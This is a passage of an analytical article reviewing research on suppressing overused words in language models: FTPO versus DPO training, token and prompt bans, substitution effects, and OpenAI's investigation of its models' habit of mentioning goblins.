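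DPO, the older method of training on preferred and rejected answers, can use the same examples, but with only one alternative at a time. It keeps widening the gap between the two tokens, which can distort the rest of the distribution. FTPO stops when the gap is wide enough. For each alternative c, let Δ_c be its logit minus that of the rejected token, and let m be the desired margin. Training then minimises

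$$L_{\text{pref}} = \frac{\sum_c w_c \log\left(1+e^{\,m-\Delta_c}\right)}{\sum_c w_c}, \qquad w_c = \min\left(1,\ \max\left(0,\ \frac{m-\Delta_c}{m}\right)\right)$$

The weight w_c shrinks as an alternative approaches the margin m and is zero from there on. By default m is 2, so the weight reaches zero when the alternative is about 7.4 times as likely as the rejected token. Two further terms penalise changes to the logits. One applies a light penalty to the alternatives and the rejected token, and only when their logits move beyond a small range. The other penalises changes to all remaining tokens more heavily.

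Both parts were necessary. Without a working cut-off at the margin, Gemma's quality rating fell to 19.6 and its output degenerated into single repeated words. When the researchers removed the loose hold on the alternatives and the rejected token, the rating fell to 39.7. A much tighter hold preserved quality but reduced the suppression rate to 55.9%.

### Suppression rates and side effects

The main experiment trained Gemma 3 12B with each method on lists of three lengths. Lexical diversity combines several measures of vocabulary variety, scaled so that the untrained model scores 100. The last column shows a separate rating by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 of stories roughly 30,000 tokens long.

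| Training | Patterns on the list | Suppression | Writing quality | Lexical diversity | Long stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% | 67.8 | 100.0 | 51.3 |
| FTPO | 2,000 | 92.4% | 68.9 | 101.1 | 47.5 |
| FTPO | 4,000 | 90.2% | 67.3 | 97.7 | 49.4 |
| FTPO | 8,000 | 83.4% | 67.5 | 95.1 | 52.3 |
| DPO | 2,000 | 82.0% | 63.0 | 91.0 | 36.6 |
| DPO | 4,000 | 80.6% | 58.2 | 81.9 | 34.8 |
| DPO | 8,000 | 81.4% | 54.6 | 73.9 | 26.9 |

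FTPO suppressed more of the listed patterns than DPO at every list length and did much less damage. With 2,000 patterns, though, the rating for long stories fell by almost four points, and the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, dropped from 0.590 to 0.559. With 8,000 patterns, both were slightly above their original values, so the damage did not grow steadily with list length. Language models gave all the quality ratings, and Paech and colleagues call for a check by human readers.

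The comparison with DPO also depends on a setting called β, which controls how far the model may move from its original state. The table uses a common value, 0.1. In a separate test with 1,000 patterns and β at 1.0, DPO caused almost no loss of quality but suppressed only 74.7% of the listed patterns, compared with 94.4% for FTPO on the same data. DPO can therefore preserve quality or suppress patterns reasonably well, but FTPO came closer to doing both.

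With 1,000 patterns, FTPO suppressed 89.5% in Mistral Small, which has 24 billion parameters, but only 66.4% in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Llama tended to become repetitive during this kind of training, so the researchers changed only its last layer, which turns the internal state into logits. Suppression may have been lower because other layers encode part of the habit or because the training was gentler, but the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

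### What happens to the neighbours

These suppression rates count only listed words, so they exclude substitutes such as "glimmered" for "shimmered". FTPO makes such substitutions more likely in one respect, because it trains the model to favor its own next-best tokens.

In a test run with the default settings, the logits of the rejected tokens fell by an average of 3.93 and those of the alternatives rose by 1.23, while all others fell by 0.26. A typical alternative thus became about 4.4 times as likely relative to the other unlisted words. A token ban wouldn't have changed that ratio, because it only rescales the probabilities of the remaining tokens.

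In the invented sentence about a crashing program, "goblin" had a probability of 0.40, "gremlin" 0.25, "imp" 0.05 and "bug" 0.20. If only "goblin" is on the list and training treats the other three as alternatives, applying these averages lowers "goblin" to 0.004, a suppression rate of 99%, but raises "gremlin" to 0.48. The combined probability of the three creature words falls from 0.70 to 0.58, whereas a simple token ban would have lowered it to 0.50. Real changes vary by context, so this is only an illustration, but it shows how training can have fewer side effects than a token ban and still be less effective at reducing the use of creature words.

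FTPO also works against a new habit by raising several alternatives at once, which spreads the gain, and by never raising one that starts a listed expression. The list can contain thousands of words drawn from the model's own profile, so it probably includes many near-synonyms already. "Gremlin" would avoid suppression only if the profiling had missed it, so the list's coverage matters more here than it does when the ban responds to a single complaint about goblins.

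Two of the paper's other results give indirect evidence about unlisted words. Lexical diversity in Gemma after FTPO stayed between 95% and 101% of the original, so the model's vocabulary didn't narrow to a few words. But diversity would hardly change if one overused word replaced another. The researchers also profiled a trained Gemma model again and compared its 200 most overused expressions with those of other models and of human authors. It came closer to the human authors than any other tested model did. This comparison covers unlisted words, because the overused expressions were identified afresh. But it uses the order of the expressions, not their frequency, so it can't rule out that a few of them became very common.

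### Repeated rounds of profiling

The software behind the paper could settle the question. It works in rounds, according to its documentation (Paech, *Auto-Antislop*). In the first round, the model writes without a ban, and the program profiles the text and draws up a ban list. In the next, the model writes from the same prompts with the ban in place, and the program profiles the new text in the same way. The program can then extend the list and run another round, saving each round's additions in separate files.

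This design comes very close to the test for displacement, since the program counts unlisted words as well, both without and with the ban.

Comments in the paper's configuration file for the 2,000-item list describe further rounds as a way to "catch slop that emerges after the initial set is banned", and two rounds as enough to catch most of it. But in the same file, all the quotas for adding words or phrases after the first list are zero, so the program profiles the text written under the ban but adds nothing automatically. Paech and colleagues report no results from later rounds to support the remark that two are enough. They evidently expected new tics to appear after a ban, but how many appeared, and how often, is unknown.

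### A count of the replacements

Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, counted what models used after a ban, but only for character names. They gave each of 20 models or model variants a list of its own 20 most frequent names and told it not to use them. The ban was an instruction in the prompt, not a block on tokens, so a model could in principle ignore it. Each model wrote about 200 stories with the list and about 200 without it, in English, Spanish, French and German.

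Since characters usually need some name, a ban on names almost always leads to substitutes. The useful question is whether the new names are varied or whether a few of them take over. The researchers measured this with the probability that two randomly chosen characters have the same name:

$$SR = \frac{\sum_i c_i(c_i-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

Here c_i is the number of characters with name i, and N is the total number of named characters. The sum splits into names that were already common without the ban (a share of at least 2%) and all other names.

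Averaged over 19 models, the part of the concentration that came from the common names fell from 0.070 to 0.002, a drop of 97%, while the part from other names rose from 0.002 to 0.014. This rise is displacement, because the comparison uses the same models and the same tasks with and without the list. But the total fell by almost four-fifths, from about 0.073 to 0.016. The average share of the most frequent name dropped from 20.9% to 7.9%, and the number of different names doubled. The lists removed most of the concentration and displaced a small part of it, so Mozo Quesada and colleagues' conclusion that fixed lists merely displace it is too strong.

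The averages hide large differences between models, as the following examples of text-only runs show.

| Model | Most frequent name without the list | With the list | Chance of a shared name, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Elias (75) | Zorion and Thalric (19 each) | 0.188 → 0.022 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Tiber (68) | Hemlock (44) | 0.091 → 0.030 |
| Ministral 3 14B | Elias (30) | Veyra (42) | 0.032 → 0.017 |
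| Llama 3.3 70B | Abenteurer (4) | Zorvath (78) | 0.028 → 0.081 |

In Ministral, the new favourite was more frequent than the old one, although names as a whole became more varied. "Veyra" appeared at most 14 times without the list, so it can't have been that common already and simply gone unnoticed. Llama is the only model in which the list clearly made matters worse. Without the list, Llama gave characters proper names in only 12% of its stories, so there was little for the list to suppress. The researchers think that the list itself signalled that names were important, and they leave Llama out of the averages.

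One of the 20 variants was a Gemma 3 27B that had already undergone FTPO training, so the results can also be checked for displacement by training. The counts from Mozo Quesada and colleagues give little support to their claim that new names grew in this model as the old ones declined. Without any list in the prompt, the trained model's chance of a shared name was 0.044, about half that of the ordinary Gemma. "Tiber" was still the most common name but fell from 68 characters to 47, and "Elara" fell from 42 to at most 15. The only new name in the top three was "Flora", with 15 characters.

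"Fitzwilliam", which the researchers cite as a new favourite, reached 51 uses only when the trained model also had a ban list in its prompt. The ordinary Gemma used the name 36 times under the same kind of ban. On this evidence, training reduced the concentration of names without producing a comparable new favourite. However, the test covered one run of one model, with about 200 stories per condition, and the published top three names wouldn't show small increases spread across many others.

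After training, the same Gemma variant was half as repetitive as the ordinary one in how it opened English stories, but its most common Spanish opening did not change. A list built from English texts may not cover the equivalent habit in another language.

Mozo Quesada and colleagues also tested a list that updates itself. The model writes a story with placeholders and then proposes five sets of names. A program chooses among them, avoiding names that were common in the model's earlier output or have become common during the current run. This lowered the chance of a shared name to 0.004, and almost all of the remaining overlap came from new names. Asking for several sets accounted for most of the improvement, since it lowered the chance to 0.008 on its own. The whole procedure used 3.3 times as many tokens as ordinary writing.

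Even this result depends on what counts as the same name. With the self-updating list, Gemini's most common names were Kaelen Voss, Kaelen Thorne and Kaelen Vane, which the 0.004 figure counts as three different names. Counting only first names raises the figure to 0.010, barely better than the 0.011 for a rival method in which a second program reviews each story and requests changes.

Names are unusual because nearly any name can replace another. "Shimmer" has far fewer replacements, so each might gain a larger share of the probability freed by a ban. Mozo Quesada and colleagues predict that banning "shimmer" would make "glimmer" more frequent, but leave the experiment to future work.

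## Experiments that tell a model which words to avoid

An instruction such as "don't mention goblins" adds the word "goblins" to the model's prompt, which a token ban does not do. The word becomes less likely if training has taught the model to follow such instructions, but models also tend to repeat words from their prompts, which makes the word more likely.

A written ban can therefore fail through disobedience, where the model uses the listed word anyway, or through substitution, where it uses a near-synonym instead. Most of the experiments measured only disobedience.

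### What a mention does on its own

*Llama See, Llama Do* (Niu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) measured how mentioning a word in a short text before a question, without banning it, changed the word's probability in the answer. For example, after a statement that bananas are white on the inside, "white" became more likely as the answer to a question about mangoes. Even a single random word, such as "Promotion", became more likely when placed before the question. These words usually started with a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, and the mention could multiply it by 10 to 100.

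The researchers found this in GPT-2 XL and four Llama models, all small and now dated. They traced it to 3% to 10% of the attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier text to the current position. Switching these heads off removed most of the effect.

*Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the finding to whole sentences. If "Paris is part of France" appears in the prompt before a question about which country Tokyo is in, the model becomes much more likely to reply with the sentence about Paris. Quoting forbidden phrases in a prompt might make them more likely in the same way, although this example doesn't include a ban.

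It is less clear whether mentioning a word also makes words with related meanings more likely. In *Emergent Inference-Time Semantic Contamination via In-Context Priming*, Abram (2026) showed three Claude models five examples of someone naming a number, then asked for 20 dinner guests. Numbers that extremists use as codes shifted the guest lists of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 towards authoritarian and other dark figures, but did not shift those of the smaller Haiku 4.5 in this way. However, Sonnet's lists also became darker after lucky numbers, so the numbers' associations can explain only part of the shift.

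### The pink elephant problem

*Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback*, a 2024 paper by Castricato, Lile and colleagues, tests whether chatbots can avoid a subject named in the system prompt. It calls the forbidden subject the "pink elephant" and the subject to discuss instead the "grey elephant". Nike and Adidas are one such pair.

To train models for this task, the researchers collected about 2,500 pairs with the help of GPT-4. Another model wrote conversations in which the chatbot ends up mentioning the pink elephant, then criticised the chatbot's last reply and rewrote it without the mention. This produced 162,000 conversations. They then applied DPO, with the original reply as the rejected answer and the rewritten one as the preferred answer. The test used pairs absent from the training data, so a model could do well only by following the ban in the prompt, not by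 learning to avoid particular names.

GPT-4 judged whether each reply mentioned the pink elephant, directly or indirectly. On a sample of 200 replies, it agreed with one human judge 98.5% of the time and with another 94.5% of the time. The OpenHermes models in the table are versions of Meta's Llama 2.

| Model | Mentions without a ban | Mentions with a ban |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes 7B | 33% | 36% |
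| OpenHermes 7B, trained | 34% | 17% |
| OpenHermes 13B | 34% | 34% |
| OpenHermes 13B, trained | 34% | 15% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 33% | 25% |
| GPT-4 | 33% | 13% |

The ban did not reduce mentions in the untrained OpenHermes models. In the smaller one, it may have slightly increased them, by three percentage points, which is a little over twice the stated uncertainty. When users asked about the pink elephant directly, these models often answered, sometimes apologizing that they weren't allowed to discuss it. After training, the ban roughly halved the mentions. All these models date from 2023, so the rates are now mainly of historical interest.

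Castricato and colleagues measured disobedience, including indirect mentions, but not unwanted substitution. If the prompt forbids Nike and suggests Adidas, a reply that recommends Puma counts as a success.

### How often a model uses the forbidden word anyway

In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) measured how a model's tendency to use a banned word depends on the word's probability before the ban. Rana tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, on 2,500 prompts with one obvious answer each, such as "The capital of France is". For each prompt, Rana calculated the probability of the obvious answer without a ban, then added an instruction not to use that word and drew 16 answers.

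| Probability of the word without a ban | Prompts | Answers that use it despite the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 1,004 | 5% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 22% |
| 0.8 or more | 903 | 44% |

With P₀ as the probability without a ban, this curve fits the averages well, although individual prompts vary widely around it:

$$P(\text{word appears}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,2.95 - 2.76 P_0}}$$

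In the invented example of the crashing program, "goblin" had a probability of 40%. According to the formula, a written ban would lower that to about 14%, whereas a token ban would lower it to zero. This is only an illustration, because the formula comes from one-word answers by one model, but it shows why a written ban is least reliable where the word would otherwise be most likely.

It is also a hard test because each prompt has only one obvious answer. Models can avoid a word more easily when they can complete the task in many ways. In Candussio and colleagues' Taboo experiment, Gemma 3 4B broke the rules on only about 9% of the cards when the prompt included a ban.

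Rana didn't count substitutes. If the prompt asks for the colour of the sky at noon and forbids "blue", both "azure" and "green" count as successes.

### Whether a ban can backfire

Rana calculated each word's probability with and without the ban. For this model, the ban made the word more likely on about 16% of the 2,500 prompts. When the model always picked its most likely token, the forbidden word appeared on 624 prompts. The ban had raised the word's probability in 27% of these failures and in 13% of the successes.

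The ban's tendency to raise a word's probability mattered most for words that were unlikely to begin with. Of the 1,004 prompts where the word started below 0.2, 62 failed, and in these the ban raised the word's probability by an average of 0.41. In the other 942, it lowered the probability by an average of 0.02, so the ban had almost no effect on average across all 1,004. By contrast, most failures with very likely words happened because the ban didn't lower the probability enough.

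Rana compared the model's attention weights on the forbidden word and on "Do not" to test whether bans fail because the model registers the word but misses the "not". The word had the larger weight in 90% of failures, but also in 93% of successes, so this difference in attention can't explain why some bans fail.

A more informative test replaced the model's internal state in one layer with its state from a run without the ban. In the last layers, this raised the forbidden word's probability by up to 0.38 when the model had obeyed the ban, because it undid the suppression. When the model had used the word anyway, the replacement lowered its probability by up to 0.15, so the ban had been making the word more likely. These figures come from a corrected version of the paper, for which Rana reran all the experiments.

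In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) tested nine open models. They wrote "do not mention" followed by a word, added up to 1,024 tokens of other text, and then measured the word's probability. The probability rebounded in most of the models, most strongly when the added text stayed on the topic. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B showed little or no rebound.

Mann and colleagues' rebound figures show how much more likely the forbidden word is at a given distance from the ban than after the longest added text. Both prompts contain the ban, and a word may be more likely soon after any mention of it, so this comparison can't show that forbidding the word made it more likely. Mann and colleagues also define a score that compares prompts with and without the ban, but their rebound figures don't use it. They measured only the forbidden word's probability and didn't generate any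 text, so the results don't show how often a model would use the word despite the ban or what it would write instead.

### Whether the text stays close to the forbidden subject

*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* comes closer to measuring substitution. In it, Ramnauth and Scassellati gave Llama-3.1-8B prompts such as "Describe an arctic environment", with and without a ban on mentioning white bears. They did this for 17 concepts and measured how close each text was in meaning to the concept.

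Banning the concept raised the average similarity from 0.273 to 0.285. Asking the model to include it raised the average to about 0.395, an increase about ten times as large. The researchers interpret the small increase under the ban as a sign that the forbidden concept still influences the text.

One of the paper's control tests weakens this interpretation. When the prompt banned something unrelated, such as flowers, the similarity to the original concept was 0.297, higher than when the prompt banned the concept itself. The small shift may therefore come from having any ban in the prompt.

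The reported fall in explicit mentions from 10% to zero is also questionable, because the researchers excluded texts that used the forbidden concept from their analysis of the bans. Only 375 of 408 texts remain in the results for the direct ban. If the 33 missing texts all mentioned the concept, the true rate would be about 8%, not much below the 10% without a ban.

Some of the remaining texts look like substitution. When the prompt forbade self-harm as a subject, the model often wrote about crisis management, safety planning and psychiatric care. But the paper doesn't report how often these themes appear without the ban, so the model might have written about them anyway. The character names that Mozo Quesada and colleagues counted are better evidence, because that experiment compared how often the substitutes appeared with and without a written ban.

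### What readers notice after the words are gone

A developer who bans typical AI vocabulary usually wants text that doesn't read as machine-written. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) tested whether five people who often use language models for writing or editing could recognize machine-written text. In each round, the five read 60 nonfiction articles, half by people and half by a model, and judged which were which.

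For the last round, the researchers turned the readers' notes on how they recognise AI text into a guidebook, which covered vocabulary and other features such as tone. They gave it to OpenAI's o1-pro, along with sample articles, and asked for articles that a detector following the guidebook would miss.

The majority vote of the five readers was still correct for all 60 articles. In the previous round, when o1-pro wrote without the guidebook, the majority had missed one of its 30 articles. But the guidebook did make the AI articles harder to detect for GPTZero, a commercial detection program, which recognised 76.7% of them in the earlier round and only 46.7% in the last one. The readers also became less confident. Four of them still each recognised between 87% and 100% of the AI articles, while the fifth, who took slang and contractions as signs of a human author, recognised none.

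Vocabulary remained an important clue even when o1-pro had the guidebook. Readers mentioned it in 42.3% of their explanations for correctly identified articles, compared with 57.1% when o1-pro wrote without the guidebook. One reader objected to descriptions of wheat that "stores" a lineage and genes that are "honed". These words may be substitutes for more typical AI words, but the study doesn't show what o1-pro would otherwise have written.

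Other clues were unrelated to a word list. The names in the articles had become more varied, but the model put titles such as "Dr." and "Prof." before them much more often than human authors did. Across all rounds, readers also mentioned formulaic sentences, unnatural quotations and a lack of originality.

An earlier round shows that rewording a text doesn't necessarily make its AI vocabulary less noticeable. GPT-4o wrote articles and then paraphrased them sentence by sentence. Readers mentioned AI vocabulary in 88% of their explanations for the paraphrased articles, compared with 69.8% for ordinary GPT-4o articles. This is consistent with the original words and their replacements having a common cause, since the same model chose both.

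Russell and colleagues measured whether readers could recognise the texts, not how often the model used listed words or their near-synonyms, so we can't tell from the results whether the model used the listed words anyway or replaced them with similar ones. The results also don't isolate the effect of a word list, because the guidebook covered much more than words and the articles differed between rounds. The readers had also supplied the clues in the guidebook, which may have helped them look for other clues.

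### Long lists, categories and positive instructions

A longer list covers more of the unwanted class, but it also puts more unwanted words into the prompt. The experiments described here can't show which length best balances these effects, because none of them compared short lists with long ones. Rana forbade one word at a time, Castricato and colleagues forbade one subject, and Mozo Quesada and colleagues forbade 20 names.

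Telling a model to avoid a whole category could cover words that nobody thought to list. Castricato and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that is not allowed to discuss American universities but recommends Stanford. They did not test whole categories or several forbidden subjects at once, and leave both to future work.

Rana recommends not naming the forbidden word, for example by replacing a ban on "Paris" with "Do not mention any cities", but reports no test of it. Rana expects this to help only where the ban itself made the word more likely, which happened in 27% of the failures. In the other failures, a vaguer instruction might even suppress the word less than naming it would.

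*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* comes closest to a test. One version of its prompt described the white bear as a large white arctic mammal instead of naming it. The average similarity to the concept was 0.282 with the description and 0.284 with the name, so leaving out the name made almost no difference on this measure. However, a description of one concept isn't the same as a category with many members.

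Positive instructions, such as "write plainly", don't mention the unwanted words. Mann and colleagues suggest wording such as "focus on Y instead of X", but they didn't test it, and it still names X. Castricato and colleagues always combined a ban with an alternative in their prompts, so their results can't show which of the two helped.

Much of the evidence about the newest models comes from users. *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the evidence up to 1 October 2026 and found few comparable measurements of current releases. Its sources include 13 research papers and 28 online discussions or personal reviews. Some users complain that the tics persist and others report clearer prose, depending on the task and the prompt. These reports can suggest wordings to try, but they often don't identify the exact model.

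A provider that changes a model without changing its name can mislead even careful users. According to Wu and colleagues, Xiaomi replaced the model behind its MiMo-V2.6-Pro service on 25 September 2026 with a version meant to repeat itself less, but kept the name.

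## The goblin case at OpenAI

When OpenAI's models began to mention goblins, the company could search the rewards and data it had used in training, whereas users could see only what the models wrote. OpenAI published its findings on 29 April 2026. Outsiders can't check most of its figures, because they come from private conversations and training runs.

### Two words that rose together

In November 2025, OpenAI checked for verbal tics and found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The habit may have started earlier.

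"Goblin" was therefore 2.75 times as frequent as before, and "gremlin" 1.52 times. OpenAI didn't publish the starting rates, so we can't calculate how much the class's share grew, even counting only these two words. If ChatGPT had used "goblin" once and "gremlin" three times per 10,000 responses, their combined rate would have risen by 83%. If those starting rates were swapped, it would have risen by 144%.

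"Goblin" and "gremlin" both became more frequent in the same period, and OpenAI's account mentions no restriction on either word until months later. A ban on "goblin" therefore can't explain this rise in "gremlin".

### Where the goblins appeared

The habit grew with GPT-5.4, which Gizmodo dates to March 2026. In a forum post titled *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, the user pants2 complained that ChatGPT now used "goblin" in almost every conversation, and sometimes "gremlin". In one recent chat, "goblin" appeared three times in four messages, including in a warning that something "turns into legal goblins fast".

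This time OpenAI looked at which responses contained the word. ChatGPT users could choose a personality, and the one called "Nerdy" came with a system prompt that told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Dividing each group's share of the mentions by its share of the responses gives the difference in frequency:

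$$\frac{66.7 / 2.5}{33.3 / 97.5} \approx \frac{26.7}{0.342} \approx 78$$

On average, Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses. Some of this difference may come from the users who chose the personality, since they may have talked about fantasy games more than other users. OpenAI writes that the playful prompt also explains part of it.

A total for the whole service can hide such a concentration. If a word is equally common everywhere and then becomes ten times as common in a setting that produces 2.5% of responses, the total rises by only 22.5%. OpenAI doesn't report whether mentions of goblins were already concentrated in Nerdy in November, when it first counted them.

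The concentration also helped OpenAI rule out the simpler explanation that the model was repeating an internet fashion, which the company argues would have spread the goblins more evenly. But the internet may still have supplied the word. Ace Linguist's *The Gremlins and Goblins in ChatGPT* (2026), a post on a language blog, quotes an earlier post by the same blogger, who had noticed that ChatGPT often used "gremlin", "chaos" and "chaos gremlins" in casual writing. The blogger traced this vocabulary to the social network Tumblr and took it for a deliberate feature. Another user in the forum thread pointed out that engineers already use "gremlins in the machine" to describe hidden faults. Training data of this kind could explain where the model got the metaphor, but not why one personality used it so much more than the rest.

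### How OpenAI found the reward

OpenAI suspected that personality training was amplifying the habit. It used Codex, its coding agent, to help compare answers generated during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score answers with either word higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

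OpenAI doesn't state how many datasets there were, but the smallest number that gives 76.2% is 21, with 16 favouring creature words. If those words made no difference to the score, at least 16 of 21 independent datasets would favour them about once in 75 tries. With the same percentage across more datasets, chance would be an even less likely explanation. OpenAI looked at more than one reward, which makes it more likely that at least one would show such a pattern by chance, but this reward belonged to the personality that produced most of the goblins.

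The comparison used answers to the same task, but those answers could differ in more than the word "goblin". An answer with a goblin in it is probably more playful in other ways, and the playfulness rather than the word may have raised the score. A stricter test would replace "goblin" with a plain word in the same answer and score it again, but OpenAI reports no such test. The distinction matters little for the model's training, since answers with goblins got higher scores either way. It matters more for predicting which other words the reward would favour.

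### How the habit spread beyond Nerdy

OpenAI applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, yet a third of the goblin mentions appeared in responses without that prompt. To find out why, the company tracked mentions of goblins and gremlins during training, both with and without the prompt. As mentions increased with the prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it.

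Training may have raised the logit of "goblin" by a similar amount in every context, which could explain how the word spread widely but remained concentrated in the Nerdy personality. Adding about 1.1 to a rare word's logit roughly triples its probability, whether it starts at 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. Nerdy responses would therefore still use "goblin" many times more often than the others. OpenAI didn't publish logits, so this is only a possible mechanism.

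The habit can also spread through training data. Developers reuse some of a model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given texts. If the reward has made goblins more common in those answers, the next round of training teaches the model to mention them more often. OpenAI describes this as a feedback loop, and it found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It gives no number, so the share of the habit that came from this data is unknown.

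A hypothetical example shows how quickly such a loop can work. Suppose 2% of a model's answers mention goblins, and the developer keeps half of these for fine-tuning but only a quarter of the others, because the goblin answers score higher. Goblins then appear in 3.9% of the kept answers. If each new model mentions goblins as often as its training data does, and the developer selects answers at the same rates, the share reaches 7.5% after two rounds and 14% after three.

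If the developer then removes the reward, selection no longer favours goblins. In this simple model the share stays at 14%, because each new model imitates the last one. To lower the share, the developer also has to deal with the examples already in the data.

### From two suspected words to a category

In a later investigation, OpenAI added raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons to the first two creatures but judged most uses of "frog" to be legitimate. OpenAI doesn't explain in its account how it decided this. The important difference is how often the animal is relevant to the conversation, not whether it is real, since raccoons and pigeons are real too. Answers about amphibians need the word "frog", but a pigeon in an answer about a database is probably an unrequested metaphor. Counting words can't separate these uses, so a person or another model has to read the sentences.

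Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about language models, quoted the resulting rule on 28 April from the public instructions for Codex. It names all six creatures and adds "other animals or creatures", but allows them when they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". eWeek's *OpenAI Tries to Exorcise Goblins, Gremlins, and Trolls From ChatGPT* reports that the rule occurs several times in the instructions. The rule doesn't name frogs, but it covers them as animals and allows them only where they are relevant, such as in an answer about amphibians, contrary to the article's claim that it spares them.

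### Why the fix came after the next model had started training

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, about four months after the first counts in November 2025. Most of that time passed before the increase with GPT-5.4 prompted a second investigation. GPT-5.4 came out in March, so the company probably retired the personality within about two weeks of the new complaints. This assumes the goblins were the reason for retiring it, which the account implies but doesn't state.

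GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. When employees began testing the new model in Codex, they immediately noticed the goblins, and the company added the rule to the prompt. Without the rule, OpenAI would have had to delay the model for more training or release it with the habit.

Five months before the rule became public, OpenAI had a count that identified two words to watch, but it had no explanation for why the model used them. The count didn't show which reward to remove, and GPT-5.5 went into training with data that still contained mentions of the creatures.

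Users found the habit in GPT-5.5 as well. Mint's *Why did OpenAI ban its Codex AI from talking about ‘goblins’* reports that some users of OpenClaw, a program that lets a model operate the user's computer under a persona the user chooses, complained that it talked more and more about goblins unprompted. Others inferred the habit from the ban itself. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, who assumed that the model would mention goblins a lot without the ban, since companies usually keep system prompts short.

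### Whether banning goblins produced raccoons and pigeons

The rule that Willison quoted names all six creatures at once, and OpenAI mentions no earlier rule against goblins alone. These facts don't support the idea that OpenAI first banned goblins, then added gremlins and raccoons as the model switched to them.

OpenAI also seems to have found the extra creatures by looking for them. It mentions them right after describing its search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, and says they were found through "further investigation". It doesn't say whether they were in the same data. If they were, they were there before anyone could have banned them in GPT-5.5, which suggests that OpenAI discovered them late. Android Authority reports that the model overused "raccoon" and "pigeon" in testing, before it was given the rule. But the article summarises OpenAI's account, which is less explicit about that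 order, so it isn't independent evidence.

Some evidence comes from outside OpenAI. LMArena, a website where users compare the answers of two anonymous models, found that GPT-5.5 used "goblin", "gremlin" and "troll" more often. Mint reports that LMArena said it had no instruction against gremlins on its side, but OpenAI might still have added one. *55 posts tagged “system-prompts”* (Willison, 2026) describes signs that an earlier model, GPT-5, received a hidden system prompt even when developers supplied their own. The version a user extracted had no rule about creatures, though, and the simplest explanation of LMArena's finding is that GPT-5.5 was under no ban when it wrote about gremlins and trolls. The finding doesn't cover raccoons or pigeons.

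There is strong evidence that "goblin" and "gremlin" share a cause, because OpenAI's audit of the reward covered both. A common cause is plausible for the other four words, but the evidence is less direct. OpenAI writes that it had given high rewards for "metaphors with creatures" in general, but the published 76.2% figure covers only answers with "goblin" or "gremlin". Running the same comparison on answers with "raccoon" or "pigeon" would show whether the reward favoured them too.

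None of this rules out displacement after the rule took effect. GPT-5.5 might have replaced some mentions of goblins with dragons, or with playful metaphors without creatures. OpenAI's account doesn't report how often the model mentioned other creatures with and without the rule, or how much the rule reduced mentions of the six listed creatures.

Anyone with access to Codex and GPT-5.5 could have made the comparison. For users who wanted the goblins back, OpenAI published a command that copies the model's instructions, deletes every line containing "goblins" and starts Codex with the rest. A user could run the same tasks several times with each set of instructions and count all the creatures mentioned, which would separate displacement from the other two explanations. The command is itself a string filter, so it removes the rule only because the rule contains "goblins", and it would miss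 a separate line against "gremlins".

### What each fix could reach

OpenAI combined several remedies, which act at different points and cover different words.

| Fix | What it changes | Words it can reach | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retiring Nerdy | The personalities that users can choose | Any word that the Nerdy prompt encouraged | The habit in all other responses |
| Six names in the Codex prompt | The model's instructions | The six creatures | Creatures that nobody has named |
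| "Other animals or creatures" | The model's instructions | Anything the model treats as a creature | Playful metaphors without creatures |
| Removing the reward | Later reinforcement learning | Every word that the reward favoured | Habits already in the model or its data |
| Filtering training data | The examples that later models imitate | Words that the filter recognises | Substitutes that the filter misses |

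Only the first has a published result. OpenAI's chart of goblin and gremlin mentions shows a drop for GPT-5.4 Thinking, the version that reasons before it answers, which the company attributes to the end of the Nerdy personality. Based on the shares given earlier, mentions would have fallen to roughly 34% of their previous level if former Nerdy users then saw goblins at the same rate as everyone else. GPT-5.5 showed another increase over GPT-5.4, although it never had a Nerdy personality. Removing the prompt that encouraged the habit therefore didn't remove the habit from later models.

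The category clause, "other animals or creatures", addresses the main weakness of a list of names, which is that it misses words nobody has listed yet. If a developer lists only "goblins" and "gremlins", the model can keep mentioning imps until someone notices and adds them, whereas the category clause covers imps from the start. This works if training has taught the model to apply categories to cases the prompt doesn't mention, which a string filter can't do.

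Without the exception, such a wide ban would make Codex useless to someone programming a game about goblins. But the exception can also be misapplied. A user who asks about a bug in the code has arguably not asked about any creature, but a model might decide that "gremlin" is a relevant way to describe the bug. The words "absolutely and unambiguously" seem meant to prevent this.

OpenAI didn't publish a comparison of the clause with the six names alone. If goblins became rarer under the rule, the names alone could explain the drop. But the names also put six words into every Codex prompt that a model might repeat, as in the experiments by Niu and colleagues. A rule with only the category would avoid this, but it might suppress goblins less reliably.

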